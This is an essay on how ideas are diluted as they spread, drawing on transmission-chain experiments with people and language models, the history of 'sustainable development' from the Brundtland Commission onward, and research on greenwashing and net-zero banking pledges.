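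Workers with better medical knowledge lost significantly fewer facts when they worked from the original, but not in the chains, perhaps because they couldn't restore what somebody else had already dropped. Summaries that kept more of the original phrases lost fewer facts in later steps, which is some support for repeating a demand word for word. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also found that a very good early summary could preserve many facts as well as the original abstract did, or better, probably because it was easier to read. This wasn't true of the conclusion, but the finding suggests that a skilful popular account needn't be harmful.

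Access to the original text helps only partly, though. Jagiello and Hills put two people in the sixth position of each chain. One read only the previous message, while the other also read the original articles. Reading the articles cut the rate of distorted statements from 61% to 20%, but it didn't significantly reduce the negativity of what people wrote. So the original text seems to correct facts better than it corrects mood. The experiment also required people to read the original, but most members of a large movement don't have to, and those who misunderstand it most may see the least reason to check it.

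Some of the newer studies use chains of language models instead of people. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news story about library renovations through 100 steps, and repeated this 100 times. On average, 34% of the 26 facts they tracked survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but hedges such as "likely to increase" typically disappeared after one step. Unlike the human chains, the model chains muted emotion instead of amplifying it, and pulled confident and hesitant texts towards the same moderate tone.

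*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that texts drift towards common end points, more strongly in toxicity than in length. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), accuracy declined faster once the researchers stopped telling the models to be accurate. None of this replicates the experiments on people, but the quick loss of qualifiers would matter for any demand that depends on one, as the leaflet's demand depends on the word "untreated".

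Chains like these are also a harsh test. A review of experimental methods, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, accepts the criticism that people in real life usually learn from several others. It mentions an experiment in which people passed things on better after learning once from each of two people than after learning twice from the same one. Performance can also improve along a chain. In an experiment by Tessler and colleagues (2021), eight people played an unfamiliar video game one after another, each with two lives, and left a message for the next player. They improved about as fast as a single person with unlimited lives. Each player could test the advice in the game, but later participants in the triclosan chains had no way to check what they were told. Movements may therefore lose less of their content when people can check the claims for themselves.

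Because of this worry, effective altruists prefer channels that preserve nuance, such as long conversations and conferences. This reasoning is known as the fidelity argument. Its standard example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the pay, which one headline turned into "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The main objection is that if a movement avoids low-fidelity channels, other people will still describe its ideas there, often badly, with nobody present to correct them. This objection seems strongest once a movement is famous.

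### Why later adopters join

Even a text that everyone has read won't protect an idea that people adopt for some other purpose. The best-known studies of this problem are about organisational practices rather than social movements. Tolbert and Zucker (1983) examined how American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. Reformers wanted cities to hire staff through examinations and formal rules instead of political connections. The reform spread quickly in states that required it and gradually elsewhere, where cities' reasons for adopting it seemed to change.

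Before about 1915, a city's characteristics helped to predict whether it would adopt the reform, which suggests that early adopters had particular problems to solve. Later, those characteristics no longer predicted adoption, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the reform had become something a respectable city was expected to have. They inferred this by elimination, though, and the later cities may have had practical reasons that the study didn't measure. The study also recorded only whether cities adopted the procedures, so it doesn't show whether officials in late-adopting cities were more likely to keep giving jobs to their friends.

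Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) studied how more than 2,700 American hospitals adopted total quality management, a set of methods for continually studying and improving how an organisation works. Early adopters tended to adapt the methods to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to use the standard version and gained mainly legitimacy.

So the hospitals that stuck most closely to the standard version seem to have got less practical use out of it, which complicates the advice to go back to the original text. Suppose a neighbouring town copied the river by-law word for word, including the location of the outlet, but nobody there asked where the local waste comes from. On paper, the town's concept of clean water would rule out everything the leaflet ruled out. The two lists would show no dilution, and the loss would appear only in practice, as decoupling.

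Mark Zbaracki (1998) used interviews and archives to study how managers came to talk about total quality management. They heard success stories, built their programmes around them, and then reported their own experiences selectively, which produced more success stories. The public account became too optimistic, and the next managers learned from it. Each person retelling the story has a motive to leave out the failures. For example, a hospital director who has spent two years on a programme is unlikely to open a conference talk with the wards where it achieved nothing.

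Hospitals are an imperfect comparison for movements, because a hospital may face pressure from its peers or regulators, while a volunteer who no longer cares about the river can stay at home. But mainstream adoption mostly involves organisations such as companies, councils and universities, whose motives probably resemble those of the late-adopting hospitals more than those of the anglers. These organisations could weaken the public meaning of "clean water" even if the campaign never gained another member.

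### When vagueness helps an idea to spread

Kathy Davis argued in *Intersectionality as Buzzword* (2008) that vagueness, which so far has looked like a symptom of an idea's decline, can also explain its success. The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989 for the way race and sex can combine in discrimination against Black women. By the time Davis wrote, it had become one of the most influential ideas in feminist scholarship, although people disagreed about whether it was a theory, a concept or a way of reading texts, and about whether it concerned personal identity or the structure of society.

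Davis saw this confusion as more than a defect. She drew on work by the sociologist Murray Davis about why some social theories become popular. The idea offered a new approach to a problem that already worried her field, which was how feminists could take account of differences among women. It attracted both theorists and people doing practical research. Because it was incomplete, they could apply it to new groups, add categories or argue over its definition, and each of these kept other people talking about it.

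The same reasoning applies outside universities. The parents and the anglers could campaign together because they could all support "clean water" without deciding between water for children and water for trout. With a precise slogan, they would have had that argument at the first meeting and perhaps lost half the members. People often explain the popularity of "sustainability" in a similar way.

One successful concept can't show how much vagueness contributes to success, since many vague ideas fail to spread. Intersectionality also began by rejecting a fairly definite argument. Crenshaw discussed a case in which Black women had sued General Motors, and the court saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, though they were white. If people who now use the word would still reject that reasoning, the concept has kept some of its original content, even if it's unclear how it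 applies to borderline cases.

Ambiguity causes problems when somebody has to make a decision. Scholars can disagree for decades about what intersectionality means and still publish useful work, but a council has to decide whether to close the outlet, and the factory can then quote the parents against the anglers. Ambiguity seems safest in the parts of an idea that nobody will need to enforce. For instance, the leaflet could leave open why people should care about the river and still state exactly what may enter it.

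Movements have a strong incentive to be vague about other things too. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a population of around a billion people whose attitudes towards a movement follow a bell curve. At first, only those at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average join, which is about 72,000 people. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 adds 35,000, so a small gain in appeal makes the movement almost 50% bigger. The bell curve is an assumption, but the example shows why organisers might be tempted to drop an unpopular demand or stop mentioning it.

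Cotton-Barratt warns that a movement that removes its unpopular parts could easily throw out something valuable. It might also have trouble changing its mind. If the organisers in his example had attracted the extra 35,000 by softening a demand, about a third of the members would have joined the softer version. Those members could fairly say they had never signed up for the original demand.

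## Sustainability: a concept broad enough for everyone

The concept of sustainability may have been vague from the start, because it began as a bargain between people who disagreed. If so, the governments and companies that later took it up had little content to remove, and it is a poor example of dilution. People who worry about dilution still often cite the word "sustainable", which companies now attach to fish, cars and underwear. The usual account is that environmentalists had a demanding idea and lost it as governments and companies adopted it.

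### From limits to growth to sustainable growth

In the early 1970s, many environmentalists thought that economic growth was the problem. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study for the Club of Rome, made this case. The remedy at the time, according to EBSCO's *Our Common Future Is Published*, was a "steady-state" economy. Also in 1972, Edward Goldsmith and Robert Allen of the British magazine *The Ecologist* wrote that a sustainable society would depend on stability instead of expansion, so "sustainable" as they used it ruled out permanent growth.

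Governments also met in Stockholm that year for the first UN conference with "environment" in its title. The conference produced the first global set of principles for environmental cooperation (Chasek, 2020, *Stockholm and the Birth of Environmental Diplomacy*). Poorer countries worried that international environmental rules would hold back their development and mostly benefit rich countries.

The phrase "sustainable development" appeared in 1980 in the World Conservation Strategy, a plan led by an international conservation union. The strategy linked conservation with development, but Robinson (2004), in *Squaring the circle*, notes that it concentrated on the ecological conditions for staying within limits. In 1983 the UN General Assembly set up a commission to study the two together. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister and environment minister of Norway, chaired the commission,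 whose 22 members came from 21 countries.

*The Brundtland Commission* (2013), a history based on the commission's archives, describes how hard it was for the commissioners to agree. At first they all accepted that environment and development supported each other. Then, at a public hearing in Oslo in June 1985, the Indonesian member, Emil Salim, asked a Swedish conservationist how anyone could reconcile economic growth and environmental damage if the two had the same cause. The conservationist replied that this was what the commission was supposed to find out.

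The members also disagreed about who was responsible for the damage. Shridath Ramphal, then head of the Commonwealth, attacked a draft that blamed the world economy in general terms. He argued that poor countries received other people's acid rain and hazardous waste, and farmed their land until it eroded, because global inequality left them little choice. Over the next year the drafts alternated between blaming poverty and blaming affluence. By mid-1986 the members were nearly deadlocked over whether rich countries would have to share their wealth if technology couldn't solve the problem.

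In June 1986 Nitin Desai, an Indian economist working for the commission, proposed a solution: development is sustainable if it meets present needs without compromising the ability to meet future needs. Almost anyone could accept that definition, but the rest of his paper was more demanding. Desai wrote that the affluent should keep their consumption at levels that were ecologically possible and that everyone could eventually reach. Growth was acceptable in any country, but only if it was sustainable and didn't exploit others. He also said that physical limits existed, although they were hard to locate.

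The World Commission on Environment and Development published its final report, *Our Common Future*, in 1987 and kept the sentence almost unchanged. The report said more about poverty and less about affluence than some of the drafts had. It still described limits on what the environment can provide, but they were no longer absolute. They were "imposed by the state of technology and social organization," so better technology could raise them. A person could now support sustainable development and permanent growth at the same time.

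Low-income countries gained a promise that the essential needs of the world's poor would have "overriding priority", and a recommended growth rate of at least 3% a year. Environmentalists gained the commission's support for making every part of government, including finance, energy and farming ministries, consider the environment from the start of its planning. Previously, an environment ministry had often dealt with the damage afterwards. Rich countries gained mainly because the commission put little pressure on them to redistribute wealth or change how they lived.

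Environmentalists gave up their objection to growth itself, and many of them were aware of this concession. Robinson reports that they were horrified by the commission's call for world industrial activity to increase five- to tenfold over the next century. That is a less dramatic 1.6% to 2.3% a year, but keeping total environmental damage constant would still require damage per unit of output to fall by 80% to 90%. The commission was relying on a reduction that nobody in 1987 could show was possible.

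### Vague words and definite proposals

There is good evidence that the agreement depended on vague wording. Brundtland wrote in her foreword that each member "would have chosen different words if writing the report alone". The report warned that interpretations of its definition would vary. Khan (1998), in *Sustainable Development*, records that Jim MacNeill, who ran the commission's secretariat, called the report "a political document". Umeå University's *Birth of sustainable development* traces the problem to two words. "Needs" means different things to different people, and "development" can mean either a change to a sustainable society or ordinary economic growth.

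Robinson calls this kind of vagueness "constructive ambiguity", comparing it to how diplomats leave key terms undefined so that negotiations can continue. It allowed people who had nearly reached deadlock to produce a unanimous report, and almost every world leader then endorsed the concept at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. If Desai had put a number on how much a rich household may consume, there would probably have been no agreement, so it seems unfair to compare the vague concept with a strict one that nobody was going to sign.

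But the commission was vague mainly in its definition of sustainable development. Elsewhere it made proposals specific enough for a government to accept or refuse. It wanted states to have a legal duty to maintain biological diversity and to assess how all major new policies would affect sustainable development. It wanted the International Court of Justice to have jurisdiction over environmental disputes between countries. It also proposed automatic sources of money for the transition to sustainable development, so that funding wouldn't depend on each government's generosity.

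Most people who repeat the definition leave all of this out, and usually the next few lines too, in which the commission named the needs of the poor as the first of two key concepts. This resembles the experiment with medical abstracts, where workers in a chain often lost the main conclusion as they shortened the text. A company selling patio heaters can far more easily argue that it meets the needs of the present than show that it gives overriding priority to the essential needs of the world's poor.

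Neither reading is entirely right. The members never agreed on how much growth the planet could bear, so later users had no shared position on that question to dilute. But the members did agree to put the poor first, and later users could lose that priority.

### Whether a port can replace a fishery

The sentence about needs also leaves open what the present generation must hand on. Economists made this question more precise by treating nature as a form of capital, meaning a stock that keeps producing things of value. A fishery is natural capital and a port is made capital. Weak sustainability requires that total capital not fall, while strong sustainability requires that natural capital itself not fall. Robinson traces the distinction to David Pearce and his colleagues in 1989, two years after the commission finished its work.

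Suppose a coastal town has a fishery worth 40 units and buildings and equipment worth 60. The town dredges the bay to build a port, which lowers the fishery's value by 10 units and raises the value of the buildings and equipment by 12.

| | Before the port | After the port |
|---|---|---|
| Natural capital | 40 | 30 |
| Made capital | 60 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 102 |

The port passes the weak test because the total has risen by 2, but it fails the strong test because natural capital has fallen by 10. The mayor and the fishermen can therefore both quote the commission's definition. The mayor says that future residents will meet their needs with income from the port, and the fishermen say that those residents will need the fish.

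The result of the weak test depends heavily on how accurately the fishery is valued. If the bay is also a nursery for fish that people catch further along the coast, the real loss might be 13 units, which would make the total fall by 1. The port also wears out, while a healthy fishery renews itself. If the port's 12 units lose 5% of their value every year and nobody pays for repairs, they are worth about 9.8 after four years, which is less than the fishery lost. The test also does not measure how gains and losses are distributed. A shipping company could own all 12 new units while a few fishing families bear the whole loss.

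A very strict version of the strong test has problems too, because it would forbid cutting down a wood to build a hospital. A milder version would let the port's owners make up for the loss by restoring a wetland worth 10 units. Robinson describes another version, in which people must maintain only the natural stocks that have no substitute, however much other capital grows. The town would then have to decide whether its fishery is one of those stocks.

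Legal scholars who defend the concept argue that its founders meant something closer to strong sustainability. They reason that nobody can replace an extinct species, that scientists don't fully know what natural systems do for people, and that the poor tend to depend on those systems most. They also point out that the weak test could justify clearing America's forests from colonial times to the twentieth century, because it helped build a rich economy. These are good reasons to prefer the strong test, but they don't show that the commission chose it. Its members accepted that better technology and more capital could help meet future needs, and they gave no rule for trading one kind of capital for the other.

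### Whether the concept is empty or mistaken

Critics of sustainable development make some of their best arguments about its clearly stated claims, though they often get credit only for complaining that it can mean anything.

Sharachchandra Lélé published his critical review in 1991, the year before the Rio summit. According to a summary by Washington State University, he rejected the assumptions that poverty causes environmental damage and that growth is needed to stop that damage. He also doubted that growth reliably reduces poverty, or that involving local people guarantees fairness or good care of the land. *Sustainability and Sustainable Development* quotes his best-known verdict, that the concept was "an attempt to have one's cake and eat it too".

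Lélé found some of the concept's goals ambiguous, but his criticism of its view of poverty implies that it had some content. If he was right, a government could follow the mainstream advice faithfully and still fail. Defenders reply that people with no other way to survive clear forests and overgraze poor land, and that the damaged land then keeps them poor. This can be true even if rich consumers cause much of the damage. The Swiss Federal Office for Spatial Development's *Brundtland Report* notes that the commission itself blamed both Southern poverty and Northern consumption. Lélé's objection therefore seems stronger against the commission's emphasis on poverty and growth than against its whole analysis.

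Redclift (2005), in *Sustainable Development (1987–2005)*, attacks the idea of needs because they differ between cultures and change from one generation to the next, partly as a result of development itself. One society may insist on fresh air and open spaces, while another accepts more pollution in return for more wealth. Telling each society to decide for itself doesn't help much, because somebody still has to say who decides and on what basis. Redclift also asks what people are supposed to sustain. It could be natural resources or present levels of consumption, which require nearly opposite policies.

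In one philosophical defence of the concept, the answer is to sustain practices, such as ways of farming or fishing, that meet basic needs and can continue ecologically, socially and economically. This deals with much of Redclift's problem, since the need for food and clean water varies far less than the wish for a car. But it gives little guidance on how many cars people may have once everyone's basic needs are met, which was one of the questions that nearly stopped the commission.

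Robinson discusses three fears that the Canadian writer Gibson expressed in 1991: that the concept was vague, would attract hypocrites and would foster delusions. He thinks the charge of hypocrisy did some good by pushing companies towards measuring their conduct and letting outsiders check it. The charge of delusion is harder to answer, because whether the world economy can grow many times over without crossing ecological limits is partly a question of fact, which a better definition wouldn't settle.

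He adds that people who believe in growth and people who don't can cooperate for a while, since both want factories to use less energy and material. This is probably the best argument for the bargain, but it gets weaker as the cheap improvements run out, because the two sides will then want different things. Some critics would object even if growth proved physically possible. They say the concept distracts people from changing their relationship with nature or challenging those who hold power. Robinson considers this the most fundamental complaint and the hardest to resolve.

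The legal defenders insist that the concept has a fairly definite meaning as a way of making decisions. People who plan development must consider its environmental, social and economic effects together, instead of leaving the environment for others to deal with. They argue that it can't mean just anything, because no reasonable person would call it sustainable development to clear a rainforest and leave its inhabitants destitute. That is true but doesn't prove much, since hardly anybody describes a proposed project that way. The port is a better test, and two people can consider its effects equally carefully and reach opposite decisions.

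They also say that any use of "sustainability" without environmental protection at its core is wrong. They may be right about the history, but they accept that many younger people now take the word to mean "able to continue" or vaguely "green". The philosophical defence likewise blames the confusion on the governments and companies that adopted the concept at Rio and reinterpreted it. The concept's defenders rely on the dilution story more than Lélé does, because they need an original meaning that people can return to.

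### Counting definitions and policy changes

Most of these arguments rest on somebody's reading of selected texts. Researchers have made more systematic counts for the "circular economy", a related concept that became popular with governments and companies in the 2010s. In a circular economy, people keep materials in use for as long as possible and produce little waste. *Conceptualizing the circular economy* (Kirchherr, Reike and Hekkert, 2017) coded 114 definitions by what each one included.

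The definitions most often described some combination of reducing, reusing and recycling, and many did not mention that this would require changing the whole economic system. Economic prosperity was the most common aim, ahead of environmental quality. The definitions barely mentioned social equity or future generations, even though future generations were the main subject of the 1987 definition. However, a single count can't show that the concept had lost these aims, since its founders may never have included them.

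Kirchherr and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 with 221 more recent definitions and found that scholars had come to agree on some points and diverged on others. Scholars now more often called for fundamental change to the system, and they frequently gave sustainable development as the main aim. By this measure, the concept had gained content as it spread instead of being diluted. But Kirchherr and colleagues warned that some of the trends might matter more to scholarship than to practice. A bottling company, for example, could still use "circular" to mean recycling even if scholars had adopted a stricter definition.

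The best evidence on sustainable development itself concerns the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals with 169 targets that all UN members adopted in 2015. The goals are much more specific than the 1987 definition, so they are a fair test of whether precision makes governments act. *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Biermann et al., 2022) reviewed over 3,000 studies and concluded that the goals had mainly changed how people understood and talked about sustainable development. It also found some changes to institutions and policies, but the goals had rarely led to new laws or shifts in spending.

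This is fairly strong evidence that governments adopted the language more readily than the demands. But it covers only the first years after 2015, and a law can easily take longer than that to pass. It is also hard to prove that the goals caused a particular law, so the studies may have missed some of the goals' influence.

More recent figures give little reason to revise that conclusion. In its 2025 progress report, the UN judged that about 35% of the targets it could assess were on track or making moderate progress, while 18% had gone backwards since 2015. These figures measure conditions in the world, which also depend on things like wars and the pandemic, so they don't show how much the goals themselves helped.

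Politics has changed more. Around the thirtieth anniversary of the Brundtland report, IISD's *The Message of the Brundtland Commission Continues to Resonate, Thirty Years On* said that few people would publicly dispute that humanity should be heading towards sustainable development. In March 2025 the United States told the UN General Assembly that it rejected the Sustainable Development Goals, calling them a threat to its sovereignty. A government has little reason to reject goals that require nothing of it, so the rejection is weak evidence that the goals have kept some content, though the United States may also have been rejecting what they symbolised.

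### What people lost and what they had never agreed

The before-and-after test gives different results depending on who counts as a founder. If Goldsmith and Allen are the founders, the concept has lost its central prohibition, because most people who now call an economy sustainable don't mean that it has stopped growing. But this loss came before mass adoption. The commission's members made the change themselves between 1984 and 1987, in minuted meetings and for reasons they argued over at length, which looks much more like compromise than dilution.

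Some environmentalists rejected "sustainable development". Robinson observes that academics and campaigners tended to say "sustainability", partly to avoid suggesting that development meant growth, while governments and companies preferred "sustainable development". Using a separate word didn't protect the idea for long, because by 2004 Robinson already saw governments and companies adopting "sustainability" too.

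The priority for the poor is the clearest loss from what all the commission's members endorsed. Redclift argues that after the 1980s the discussion moved away from human needs towards rights, and that people usually attached "sustainable development" to existing policies that might benefit from "re-branding". To shoppers and advertisers, a "sustainable" label on a fish or an investment fund no longer implies anything about poverty. Diplomats at the UN still use the concept in something like the original way, since ending poverty is the first of the UN's 17 goals.

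Other items don't belong on the first list. The members never agreed on how much the affluent may consume, how much wealth rich countries should share, or whether a port can make up for the loss of a fishery. People who say that companies stripped sustainability of its content often have demands on these questions in mind. Companies may well have helped keep those demands out of later policy, but that would be opponents defeating a demand rather than diluting a shared concept.

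The requirement to consider environment and development together has had the most success. At Rio in 1992, governments declared that environmental protection must be an integral part of development, and treaties on climate and biological diversity opened for signature at the same meeting. The European Union later made sustainable development one of its treaty objectives, and in 2001 the state of Oregon made sustainability its official policy. But the concept doesn't fully explain such laws, since the United States began requiring federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects in 1970, long before the commission existed.

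Commitments to sustainability are also often decoupled from practice. *Sustainable Development* (2020), a critical assessment of the concept's record, argues that leaders who supported it at Rio didn't follow their words with "matching deeds". Even when officials obey the law, the law may require only a procedure. An American agency can lawfully approve a project after studying all the damage it will do and publishing the full results.

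## Greenwashing: environmental claims without matching conduct

Greenwashing requires a flattering claim, so an agency that publishes an honest study of the damage a project will do isn't greenwashing, however bad the project is. The New York environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the word in a 1986 essay to describe hotels that put up notices asking guests to reuse their towels to save the environment. The hotels saved money on laundry, and he saw little or no effort to waste less energy elsewhere.

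Companies were greenwashing before the term existed. Around the first Earth Day in 1970, American utilities spent an estimated $300 million advertising themselves as clean, about eight times what they spent on research into reducing pollution.

The towel notice is an awkward example of greenwashing because washing fewer towels does save water and energy. If Westerveld was right, the notice misled guests by giving the impression that the hotel cared about the environment in general. *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) allows for this by defining greenwashing as combining poor environmental performance with positive communication about it. The paper calls poor performers "brown" and good ones "green", and either kind can be vocal or silent. A silent brown firm can start greenwashing by launching an advertising campaign, and a vocal green firm can do so by letting its performance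 slip while it keeps advertising. One of the paper's examples is General Electric, which advertised its environmental work in a campaign called "Ecomagination" while lobbying against new clean air requirements.

This definition classifies whole firms, which gives some odd results. A steelworks that truthfully advertises a 30% emissions cut would count as greenwashing if its emissions were still very high, while a clean company that lies about one product might not. For a single claim, it makes more sense to compare the impression it gives with the conduct behind it.

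### Mistakes, silence and empty policies

Delmas and Burbano also discuss ten LG refrigerator models that carried Energy Star, a US government-backed label for efficient appliances. The listed energy figures were wrong, and the refrigerators didn't meet the standard. Delmas and Burbano treat this as greenwashing, but a wrong figure can also be an honest error. The buyer pays the same electricity bill in either case.

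The direction of a firm's mistakes gives some indication of whether they are honest. Honest errors should sometimes make a product look worse than it is. If errors in both directions are equally likely, ten in a row that favor the company would happen by chance about once in a thousand. A marketing department that only rechecks figures it dislikes could produce the same pattern without anyone lying, though that seems closer to greenwashing than to bad luck. The firm's response when it learns of a mistake is also revealing.

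Some companies do the reverse and keep quiet about real environmental measures, a practice called greenhushing. In *Greenhushing*, Font, Elgammal and Lamond (2017) found that rural tourism businesses in the Peak District, an English national park, mentioned only 30% of their sustainability measures online. Companies may do this to avoid charges of hypocrisy, to stay out of political fights, or because customers suspect that green products work less well.

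Decoupling needn't involve any advertising. The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations have many formal rules and departments because outsiders expect them, even though they seem to do little for the work. A firm with a planning department looks properly run, which brings it money and the benefit of the doubt. But rules that please outsiders often get in the way of the work, and different outsiders may want conflicting rules. The organisation therefore keeps the rules on paper and lets people carry on as before.

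Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to keep inspection to a minimum because it would reveal the gap. The river town's council fits this pattern, since it adopted the by-law but never tested the outlet. In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a less visible kind of gap, in which people carry out a policy faithfully but the policy does little to achieve its stated goal. For example, a bank could measure the emissions of every company it lends to, publish the figures each spring, and go on lending to the same companies.

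### How common greenwashing is

Companies rarely admit to greenwashing, so researchers have to judge their claims, and the results depend heavily on how they do it. The European Commission states on its *Green claims* page that 53% of green claims give vague, misleading or unfounded information. The figure comes from *Environmental claims in the EU* (McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues, 2020), a study that two consultancies carried out for the Commission.

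They first randomly sampled 1,305 products and services in web shops and 1,616 advertisements across 15 countries. About 35% made an explicit environmental claim in words or a logo, and 23% contained at least one that the evaluators considered potentially misleading. Legal experts then examined 150 claims closely and judged 80 (53%) misleading.

The experts judged a claim misleading if it was unclear, inaccurate or unsubstantiated. They found only 47 of the 150 claims (31%) inaccurate. Twelve of the 80 misleading claims were accurate and substantiated but unclear. One expert found an "organic meat" claim clear, accurate and substantiated, but called it misleading because the packaging lacked the EU's organic logo. Other claims had more serious faults, such as a packet of pasta labelled "certified GMO-free" when this applied only to the feed of the hens that had laid the eggs.

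The 150 claims weren't a random sample either. The researchers gave low priority to claims linked to legal requirements or official labels, which are probably among the more reliable. Their choice also depended partly on which kinds of product had already seemed misleading to the evaluators. McGuinn and colleagues urged readers to be cautious because many claims fell into grey areas, but the Commission's page omits this warning.

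The figure from the European Commission's 2021 website check has a similar problem. *Screening of websites for ‘greenwashing’* reports that national authorities had reason to believe that 42% of the claims were exaggerated, false or deceptive. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the authorities had examined 344 "seemingly dubious" claims. The 42% is therefore a share of claims that already looked suspicious, and the share for all green claims could well be lower. According to the Norwegian consumer authority, Forbrukertilsynet, 37% of the claims used vague terms such as "eco-friendly", and in 59% of cases the trader offered no easily accessible evidence. A parallel study led by the British competition authority covered close to 500 websites and, as Delano reported, found possibly misleading tactics on four in ten.

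Surveys that apply stricter tests find more greenwashing. The marketing firm TerraChoice found that over 95% of the products it surveyed in 2008 and 2009 made claims with at least one of the faults it calls the "seven sins", which range from vagueness to lying. For *Too Good To Be True* (2021), the campaign group ECOS checked claims on 82 plastic products and judged nearly half of the claims unclear or irrelevant to plastic pollution, and a quarter unreliable.

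More recent figures mostly count accusations of greenwashing. RepRisk, a Swiss data company, found that the number of companies linked to greenwashing fell by 12% in the year to June 2024, the first fall in six years, although severe cases rose by about 30%. The overall number may have fallen because companies became more honest or because they stopped talking about the environment.

### When buyers can't tell honest claims from false ones

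Even a modest share of false claims can do a lot of damage. Suppose a green product costs $3 more to make than an ordinary one, and buyers would pay $4 more for a product they knew was green. Buyers and sellers then have a gain of $1 to share. But buyers can't tell which claims are honest, and know only what share of claims are. If they pay the average value of what they get, they will pay an extra $4 times that share. Once more than a quarter of claims are false, that comes to less than $3, and honest producers can't recover their extra cost.

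| Honest claims | Extra price | Honest firm's gain | Greenwasher's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 2.4 | -0.6 | 2.4 |

Honest firms break even when 75% of green claims are honest, because the extra price then just covers the extra cost. At 80% they still earn a little and stay, but at 60% they lose 0.6 on every unit and leave. Once they start to leave, the share of honest claims falls further, and buyers end up paying nothing extra for "green". The economist George Akerlof described the same process in 1970, using the example of second-hand cars.

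The position at 80% isn't safe either. A greenwasher there earns sixteen times the extra profit of an honest firm, which gives others a strong incentive to greenwash. To make lying less profitable than honesty, the expected penalty has to exceed the 3 per unit that a greenwasher saves. If authorities catch one false claim in ten, the fine must be more than 30 per unit. American firms had little reason to fear a penalty. Delmas and Burbano count 37 environmental advertising cases by the US Federal Trade Commission in the 1990s, none in most of the following decade, and five in 2009.

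The share of claims that buyers believe are honest matters as much as the true share. If 80% of claims are honest but buyers think only 70% are, they will pay 2.8 and drive out the honest firms by mistake. Critics who announce that most green claims are lies could therefore help drive those firms out. Naming particular firms that make false claims is much more helpful. If 60 of 100 claims are honest and campaigners expose 20 of the false ones, 60 of the remaining 80 are honest, which brings the market back to 75%.

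The example assumes that firms go green only to charge a higher price. Hotels would still save money from the towel notice even if no guest believed it. False claims should do the most harm to expensive measures that customers can't check.

### Whether greenwashing lowers trust in honest claims

Burbano told Columbia Business School that greenwashing by some firms reduces consumers' trust even in firms that are making a real effort. Experiments give this claim some support. Peter Darke and Robin Ritchie studied advertising in general in *The Defensive Consumer* (2007) and reported that people deceived by one advertisement became more distrustful of later ones, including those from other companies. Wang, Ma and Bai tested environmental claims in *The spillover effects of greenwashing behaviours* (2020) and found that greenwashing by one brand lowered people's intention to buy green products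 from other brands in the same industry.

These studies measured stated reactions soon after people learned of the deception, and those reactions may fade before the next shopping trip. The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 provides better evidence about real purchases. American regulators revealed that the company had fitted diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the scandal also reduced American sales of other German carmakers. Buyers seem to have blamed German carmakers as a group, so their distrust wasn't only about environmental claims.

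But people have to notice a deception before it can make them distrustful. Schmuck, Matthes and Naderer (2018), in *Misleading Consumers with Green Advertising?*, found in two experiments that false claims made people suspect greenwashing, while vague ones didn't, even among people who knew a lot about the environment. This suggests that exposed false claims make buyers doubt the word "green". Vague claims don't reduce trust, but enough of them may dilute the word until buyers take it to mean a recyclable lid. Since nobody feels cheated, there may be little demand to stop this.

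### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

A promise about the future is harder to judge than a claim about a refrigerator, because years pass before anyone can show that it was false. In April 2021, 43 banks launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, sponsored by the UN's environment programme. Members promised to bring the emissions they finance through lending and investment to net zero by 2050, which means that removals balance any remaining greenhouse gas emissions. They also promised to set targets for 2030 or sooner within 18 months of joining. Membership grew to more than 140 banks, with roughly 40% of the world's banking assets.

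Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, and within about a month the other five of the six largest American banks had followed. Republican politicians had been threatening climate alliances with antitrust action, and Donald Trump was about to return to office. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the requirement to align with 1.5°C of warming. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer anyway. In October 2025 the members voted to end the alliance and keep its guidance available to any bank.

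Leaving doesn't prove that a bank was insincere, and several said they would keep their own targets, though Wells Fargo dropped its goal of net-zero financed emissions in February 2025. The banks' conduct as members is better evidence. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) found that banks with net-zero commitments hadn't cut lending to the sectors they had targeted any more than other banks had, and hadn't increased their financing of renewable energy. Their borrowers weren't more likely to set climate targets either, which counts against the defence that the banks were instead persuading their clients.

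This looks a lot like decoupling, although the study covers only the first few years of a plan that ran to 2050, and large banks can't change their loan books quickly. Still, the alliance had interim targets partly so that people could judge it before 2050. The exits also suggest that membership had some downside for banks, but much of it seems to have come from politicians who objected to the pledge itself, so a bank could have faced it without changing its lending.

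### Whether hypocrisy can bind

Some people think insincere promises are still useful because critics can later hold the promiser to them. Delmas and Burbano describe a campaign against Safeway, a supermarket chain with the slogan "Ingredients for Life". Campaigners in British Columbia who wanted to reduce pollution from salmon farms that used floating nets targeted Safeway, which sold farmed salmon, because it claimed to be a good environmentalist. Their advertisement in the *New York Times* showed dead seals and salmon faeces under the heading "Ingredients for Extinction". Delmas and Burbano report that the strategy succeeded.

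Promises can also change an organisation from inside. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting procedure for show, while its officials kept allocating money as they liked. To make the procedure look real, they hired people trained in it. The new staff believed in the procedure, and as they gained influence the agency began to follow it. A company that sets up a sustainability department for its image could similarly end up acting on its environmental claims, though one agency can't show how often this happens.

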